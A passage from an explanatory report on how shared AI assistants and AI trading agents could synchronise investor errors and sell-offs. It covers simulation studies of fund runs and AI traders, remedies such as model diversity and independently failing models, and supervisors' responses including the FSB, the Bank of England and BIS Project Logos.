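where σ is the market's daily volatility, s is how much the agents' combined net trading fluctuates relative to normal volume, and κ is how strongly their selling feeds on itself. Calculated from the first half of each simulation, it explained 56% of the variation in tail liquidation in the second half, across simulations held back for testing. Provider concentration explained none. The test is easier than it sounds, since the formula and the simulated markets come from the same model.

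Platforms could calculate the index without revealing any client's trades, because it needs only totals. They could add random noise to each total to protect individuals. With a million or more clients, a trading limit based on the noisy totals worked about as well as one based on exact figures.

### When investors rush to leave a fund

Investors may also sell because they expect others to sell. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested this with AI agents in place of investors.

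Fifty investors each own one share of a fund. Twenty always stay, and the other 30 choose between redeeming their share for $1 now and waiting. To pay out $1, the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets, because it cannot sell quickly at a fair price. If W investors redeem, each of those who stay receives

[(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)] × 2θ dollars,

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments. With θ = 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody else redeems, $1.00 if 20 others do and $0.79 if 29 do. An investor should stay only if she expects fewer than 20 others to leave. Below θ = 0.5 she should always redeem, and above about 0.77 she should always stay.

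Some of the agents used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. They played 500,000 rounds and kept a running estimate of each choice's value. When payoffs were certain, they all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed invested when it was higher. The researchers then let the fund fail at random, so that θ became the probability of a payout instead of determining its size. Staying had the same average payoff as before, but the agents now all redeemed up to a θ of roughly 0.85, well into the range where staying was better.

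Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so that staying pays $2 in 80% of rounds and nothing in the rest, for an average of $1.60. After each round, an agent's new estimate is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest payoff. Five failures in a row reduce an estimate of $1.60 to $0.94, less than the certain $1 from redeeming. Such runs are rare, but they do occur over thousands of rounds. The agent then redeems and seldom tries staying again, so its low estimate goes uncorrected. Each agent that redeems also makes staying worse for the others. When failed funds paid back $0.75 instead of nothing, with the same average return, the agents no longer redeemed when staying was clearly better.

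The other agents were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that reasons before it answers. Random failures hardly affected them, because they calculated average payoffs instead of learning from experience. They also stayed when the fund was strong and left when it was weak. When the fund was neither strong nor weak, some redeemed and others stayed, despite identical instructions. They usually calculated the break-even number of redemptions correctly but made different guesses about what the others would do. Agents that share a model may therefore still decide differently when a problem has no single right answer.

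Private information made the copies reason more alike. When each received a slightly different estimate of θ, they all concluded that an investor would redeem if its own estimate fell below some threshold. Anand and colleagues (2026) write in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary of the research, that this leads the models to take the same action, but it does not always do so. In one case described in the paper, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates lay on different sides of the threshold.

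Language models seemed less steady when they could see an institution weakening. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had seven models play depositors at a bank. In each run, 15 copies of one model could withdraw their money at any point over 12 rounds. The bank could survive if enough of them stayed, but it failed in 77% of runs. Letting depositors form coalitions whose members had to give notice before withdrawing cut the failure rate to 26%.

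The design may have made failures more common. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used that probability to decide at random whether the agent withdrew. An agent that gives 5% in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds, so even slight caution can drain the bank.

### Investors who ask for research and decide for themselves

Kohli's simulation estimates how far prices fall when automatic rules sell shares, and its agents never try to guess what others will do. Anand and colleagues test whether AI agents choose to leave a fund when others' departures would hurt them, in a game with no automatic rules or market price. The language models' muted response to random failures is therefore weak evidence of what would happen at a wealth manager whose risk rule sells before any model has reasoned about the situation. Similarly, varied risk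 rules would not necessarily stop investors who fear being the last to leave.

Neither study includes a person who uses an assistant for research. Kohli's agents are formulas that trade for their clients, and the agents in the fund experiment receive all the relevant numbers, so they have nothing to look up. An investor who asks a chatbot about the retailer can ignore the answer or wait a week, which should spread sales out. In Mercer's survey, only 5% of asset managers gave AI any authority over recommendations or trades. Assistants might also discourage some sales, because the AI traders that Ouyang and Sui studied tended to keep shares that had lost money.

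People worried about their savings can also make a sell-off worse. On the afternoon of a crash, many may ask the same assistant whether to sell. If it gave them all the same answer, they would share an opinion about the whole market, a kind that Kohli's model mostly excludes from ordinary opinions. The researchers did not ask real assistants whether to sell in a crash. Trading data do not settle the matter either, since the lower volatility during ChatGPT outages in He's study may come from unusually turbulent comparison days.

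The closest parallel to August 2007 would be a group of funds that borrow heavily and use similar assistants to choose their shares. Even if their staff made every decision, the funds could still have to sell in the same week, because using similar assistants had led them to buy the same shares and their lenders all demanded repayment when prices fell.

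## What could keep investors' judgments apart

In Kohli's simulated market, varied risk rules and slower trading greatly reduced simultaneous selling. They would not help a good retailer that every assistant misjudges, because investors can share an error without rushing to sell. They also don't stop investors from crowding into the same shares, which is dangerous even when the shared opinion is right. Most proposed remedies address only one or two of these three problems.

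### Profit from disagreeing

Investors can profit by correcting a shared error. If an assistant's users push the retailer's shares up to $60 and a fund has good reason to think they are worth $50, it can sell them short and gain $10 a share when the price falls to $50. Alsahli (2026), in *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, expects such opportunities to grow as individuals let chatbots do their analysis. Alsahli argues that these investors will all apply the same sound methods without knowing when the methods stop working. The precedent is index funds, which buy shares regardless of value and grew from 34% of US fund assets in 2016 to 55% at the end of 2025.

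The advice that fund managers trade against chatbot users rests on a forecast, and there is little evidence that doing so is profitable. Researchers have mostly measured the returns from following a shared signal. Those returns shrank for Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy of trading on news headlines and for the strategy behind quantitative funds' losses in August 2007. Shrinking returns show that investors who follow a signal late gain little, but trading against them is profitable only if they push the price past what the company is worth.

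He's outage study gives a rough idea of how much a contrarian might have earned. While ChatGPT was working, the shares that retail investors had mostly sold returned only about 0.04 percentage points more over three days than those they had mostly bought. A fund that bought the first group and shorted the second would probably have lost that gain to trading costs.

A fund can also be right and run out of money first. Suppose it puts up $30 of its own for each share it sells short at $60, and its broker requires capital of at least 30% of the position's value. If the crowd pushes the price to $69, the fund's capital falls to $21, which is barely enough. Any further rise forces the fund to buy back shares, even though shorting them has become a better bet, and its buying pushes the price up again. Short selling can therefore correct a shared error in calm markets but make a sudden price move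 worse. A fund that thinks the crowd has underrated a company is safer, because it can buy the shares with its own money and wait.

The sceptics also have to think differently from other investors. Most institutional investors use AI in their research too, and if they all ask the same assistant which popular shares are overpriced, they will crowd into the same short positions.

### A mix of models, and which of them trade

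If dependence on a few models is the problem, investors could use more varied models. This assumes that different models will produce different trades. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) tested that assumption in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* and found that it can fail, because a model can also abstain from trading.

Each simulated market had 15 traders. Five ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, five on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and five on Mistral 7B. Every trader started with about 1,000 in cash, up to five shares and a mandate such as preserving capital or earning a steady income. It received the recent price and the news, and could buy, sell or hold.

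In one experiment, the company announced that it would lay off 20% of its staff. The factual version said that the layoffs would cut operating costs by 25% and make the company's cash last longer, but that the company would lose one of its three development teams. It also said that sales growth had been below plan for two quarters. An explanatory version added likely consequences and described how traders were reacting. The researchers ran 30 markets with each version, using the same starting conditions.

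| Model family | Chose to trade, factual text | Share of all orders | Chose to trade, explanatory text | Share of all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 14.0% | 17.5% | 74.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen | 48.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 30.8% |
| Llama | 18.0% | 22.5% | 15.3% | 11.8% |

Each family had the same number of traders, so its share of orders is its trading rate divided by the sum of all three rates. With the factual text, Mistral's share is 14 / (14 + 48 + 18), or 17.5%. The mix of orders matches the mix of installed models only if every family trades at the same rate. News changes the mix of orders only when it changes the families' trading rates by different proportions.

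All of Mistral's orders were purchases, while Qwen mostly sold, so the rewording changed the balance from 54 net sales to 55 net purchases. A supervisor who measured how concentrated the orders were among the families would have missed this change. The sum of the families' squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, was 0.44 in both versions because Mistral had replaced Qwen as the dominant family.

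Some of the disagreement also did not show up in the traders' orders. No Mistral trader sold, but some that held their shares gave pessimistic reasons for holding. An investor who consults several assistants could avoid this problem by asking each what the shares are worth instead of whether to trade.

In another experiment, the company issued new shares, increasing the total by about 30%. Adding interpretation to a plain statement of the facts raised Qwen's share of orders by 48 percentage points and lowered Llama's by 61. Yet net sales hardly changed, from 26 to 29, because Qwen's additional sales offset Mistral's additional purchases and a drop in Llama's sales. Quite different sets of opinions can therefore put similar pressure on the price.

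Mixing model families still made trading less one-sided. When Li and Bandyopadhyay used the interpretive text in markets with only one family, Mistral traders only bought and Qwen traders only sold around the announcement, every time. With all three families present, trading was completely one-sided in only 4 of 30 markets.

The two layoff texts differed in length and in what they reported about other traders, so the researchers ran a larger study with a test they had fixed in advance. The study covered six new events, including a customer contract and the sale of a division. Both versions of each announcement contained the same three factual sentences, and one added a favourable and an unfavourable comment on those facts. The researchers ran 1,500 pairs of markets for each event and repeated the whole study with different wording.

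The comments changed which families traded, and chance cannot plausibly explain the change. On average, they shifted 21% of orders between families in the main study and 14% in the repeat. It was harder to predict which families would gain, since the pattern was the same under both wordings in only three of the six events. The fall in trading was more consistent, as every family's average trading rate fell and purchases dropped by more than half. In the main study, net buying fell from about six shares per market to roughly zero. Using different models did little to keep judgments apart here because all of them responded in much the same way.

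These were small, open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, much weaker than the assistants most investors use, and they traded for themselves instead of advising anyone. The markets had no true asset value, so the caution may have been sensible. The added comments also made the text longer, and the extra length alone could have had an effect. Stronger models might react less to wording, but the arithmetic linking trading rates to shares of orders would still apply.

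Variety also has a cost if some investors have to use a worse model. Li and Bandyopadhyay derive how much more accurate a single model must be to beat a mix, assuming that investors trade equally heavily in both cases. For three equally common, equally accurate models whose errors have correlation ρ, the single model's error variance must be no more than

ρ + (1 − ρ)/3

times theirs. If the models err independently, the single model's typical error has to be 42% smaller. If ρ is 0.40, as Begin and colleagues found for small models from different developers, 23% is enough. At 0.65, the correlation between models' errors in rating résumés, it is 12%. A mix can therefore reduce shared error and crowding in individual shares, but it is worth much less accuracy when the models already err alike.

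### Training models to fail separately

A developer could train its own models to make different mistakes from one another, rather than relying on competitors to build different models. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, by Kleinberg and two colleagues, explores this idea.

Suppose a data company sells a screening tool to ten venture funds and has one collection of past start-ups to train it on. If every fund used a copy of the same model, a good founder rejected by one copy would be rejected by all ten. The researchers ask whether the company can use that collection to train ten models that are each accurate but seldom all wrong about the same founder.

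Let q be the chance that one training run produces a model that misjudges a particular founder. If the company had ten separate collections, all ten models would misjudge her with probability q¹⁰. With a single collection, the guarantee depends on a property called pointwise replicability. Training involves random choices, and a computer can repeat them exactly by reusing the same "seed". Suppose the company trains with one seed on two different collections drawn from the same population, and the two models disagree about the founder with a probability of at most s. If q is below one half, and the company trains k models on one collection with fresh seeds, then

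chance that all k are wrong ≤ (2q + √s)ᵏ.

This holds for at least a fraction 1 − √s of the collections the company might have drawn.

Stability produces variety here because a mistake must come mostly from the seed if the verdict hardly depends on which records the company happened to collect. Each new seed is then another chance to avoid the mistake.

With q = 10%, s = 1% and ten models, the bound is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, for at least 90% of collections. A more general form of the theorem covers the remaining collections and limits the overall chance to about 3%. If all ten funds used the same model, that chance would be 10%.

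The proof covers yes-or-no verdicts and assumes that the founder comes from the same population as the training records, which may not be true for a new kind of business. Even within one population, new random seeds cannot add information that the records lack. Suppose one start-up in a thousand belongs to a type that looks unpromising but does well. A training set of 1,000 start-ups has a 37% chance of including none of this type, and all ten models may then reject every such start-up. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 4,600 records.

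The data required for replicability also grow almost as fast as 1/s², if not faster, and 1/s² is 10,000 in this example. Training ten models on separate collections takes only ten times as much data as training one, so the researchers recommend that approach unless the developer needs replicability for another reason. They also point out that two models trained on separate halves of a fixed collection can fail together less often than a single model trained on all of it fails, even though each of the two is weaker.

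This approach addresses shared error, and it suits screening tools better than chatbots. The researchers leave models that share a pretrained component to future work, and many AI assistants share one. The data company may also see little reason to sell each fund a slightly weaker model when the benefit goes mainly to founders whom all the funds would otherwise have rejected.

### What a fund can do itself

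A fund can ask its staff to write down their views before opening the assistant. Participants in Choi and colleagues' South Korean pension experiment had to do this, but no group saw the advice first, so the result doesn't show whether writing down a view lowers pass-through.

A fund can make more accurate estimates by counting the assistant's view once than by letting each partner adjust towards it. Suppose five partners independently judge what a company is worth, each with a typical error of 20%, and the assistant is equally accurate. If each partner moves halfway towards the assistant's estimate and the fund averages the results, the average is typically off by 11%. If the fund instead averages the partners' original written views with the assistant's as a sixth, it is typically off by 8%.

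With a much better assistant, this procedure would be a mistake. If the assistant's typical error were only 5%, moving halfway would leave the fund off by 5%, while counting the assistant as one opinion in six would leave it off by 7.5%. The fund therefore needs to know how accurate its partners and its assistant have been, which it can learn by checking their dated written views against what happened.

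Proprietary evidence, such as interviews with a retailer's suppliers, can also keep a fund's judgment different from its rivals'. The support for this comes mainly from modelling. In Kohli's simulation, more personal views reduced crowding in individual shares but not market-wide selling. Gathering the evidence costs money, and Shimao's comparison of two GPT models suggests that the assistant may give it little weight. The fund can check whether the interviews affect the answer by asking the assistant the same question with and without them.

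Investors can easily ask an assistant for the case against an investment, but the effect on their decisions is uncertain. Winder and colleagues found that better prompts removed some of ChatGPT's bias, but they did not test whether people acted on the improved advice. The closest evidence comes from Li and Bandyopadhyay's larger study, where AI traders bought less after seeing both a favourable and an unfavourable comment. If people react similarly, hearing both sides might make them more cautious without making their opinions more varied. Investors who ask the same assistant may also get the same counterarguments.

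Investors can reduce both shared error and crowding by writing down their views before consulting an AI assistant and by gathering private evidence. These practices help less in a rush to sell, when a lender may force a fund to sell regardless of what its partners wrote down.

### What supervisors have begun

A fund that follows all this advice still cannot tell whether its competitors' assistants make the same mistakes as its own. The Bank of England noted in 2025 that firms' collective behaviour can create risks even when each firm manages its own risks well.

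Much of the official guidance addresses one firm at a time. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a Financial Stability Board (FSB) consultation from June 2026, sets out 12 practices for institutions that use AI. They cover matters such as board oversight, model selection, data governance and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The FSB describes the practices as a menu, and its decisions are not binding. A fund could choose and test its model carefully and still make the same errors as equally careful rivals.

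American rules for brokers have a similar focus. In January 2026 the self-regulator FINRA warned firms about biased models and outdated data, and told them to supervise AI-generated messages to clients like any others (Randall 2026, *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*). In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed rules for brokers and advisers that use predictive technology, but these concerned conflicts of interest, and it withdrew them in 2025. Better data may reduce shared error by making each assistant more accurate, but none of these measures would show whether clients of different brokers receive the same mistaken advice.

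The Bank of England has gone further in studying the market as a whole. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused it of a "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. In April, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), saying the Bank was already analysing AI scenarios to inform its stress tests and working with other countries' authorities on simulations of when AI traders might herd. In October, the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

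The herding simulations became a joint project with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The aim is to find out what makes the models' decisions more or less correlated. The BIS also plans to test interventions and examine how the models behave under stress.

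If the managers in Logos can move everything into cash, concentration among AI providers could affect the whole market more than it did in Kohli's simulation. Because language models make the investment decisions in Logos, the project may reveal little about people who use an assistant for research and then decide for themselves.

In the June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) raised two possible safeguards for the simulations to explore. One is to build public policy aims into the objectives of AI traders, perhaps so that they refrain from selling into a crash. Their clients might then get a worse price than clients of less restrained traders, so few investors would choose such an agent voluntarily.

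The other is a circuit breaker or kill switch that limits or stops trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. Stock exchanges already have similar rules. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the trading day, which gives buyers time to appear. But halts can backfire if people sell early because they fear being unable to sell later. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, having closed the market early on two of them.

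A trading halt pauses simultaneous selling but does not remove its causes. A fund that owes money to its lender still has to sell when trading resumes. Investors who spend the 15 minutes asking the same assistant what to do may all get the same answer.

Britain also has a regime for suppliers on which the financial system depends, known as critical third parties. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026, but the government had designated no supplier by the time of Breeden's reply. The regime is meant for failures or disruptions in a supplier's service. A model that runs without interruption but misjudges the same retailer for every client would not obviously count as either.

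By November 2026 the Bank was more worried about AI agents but still considered their use in systemically important financial functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Only 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

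Borrowing and crowded positions were already causing trouble without any obvious role for AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. When these funds cut their positions, they contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. Limits on such borrowing would reduce forced selling whether the funds got their ideas from an AI assistant, a risk model or one another.

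The Bank's simulations and possible trading halts mainly concern AI that trades, but Breeden noted in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. A shared error can start in research. A supervisor could look for such errors by asking many firms' assistants to assess the same companies, waiting for the companies' results and comparing the assistants' mistakes.
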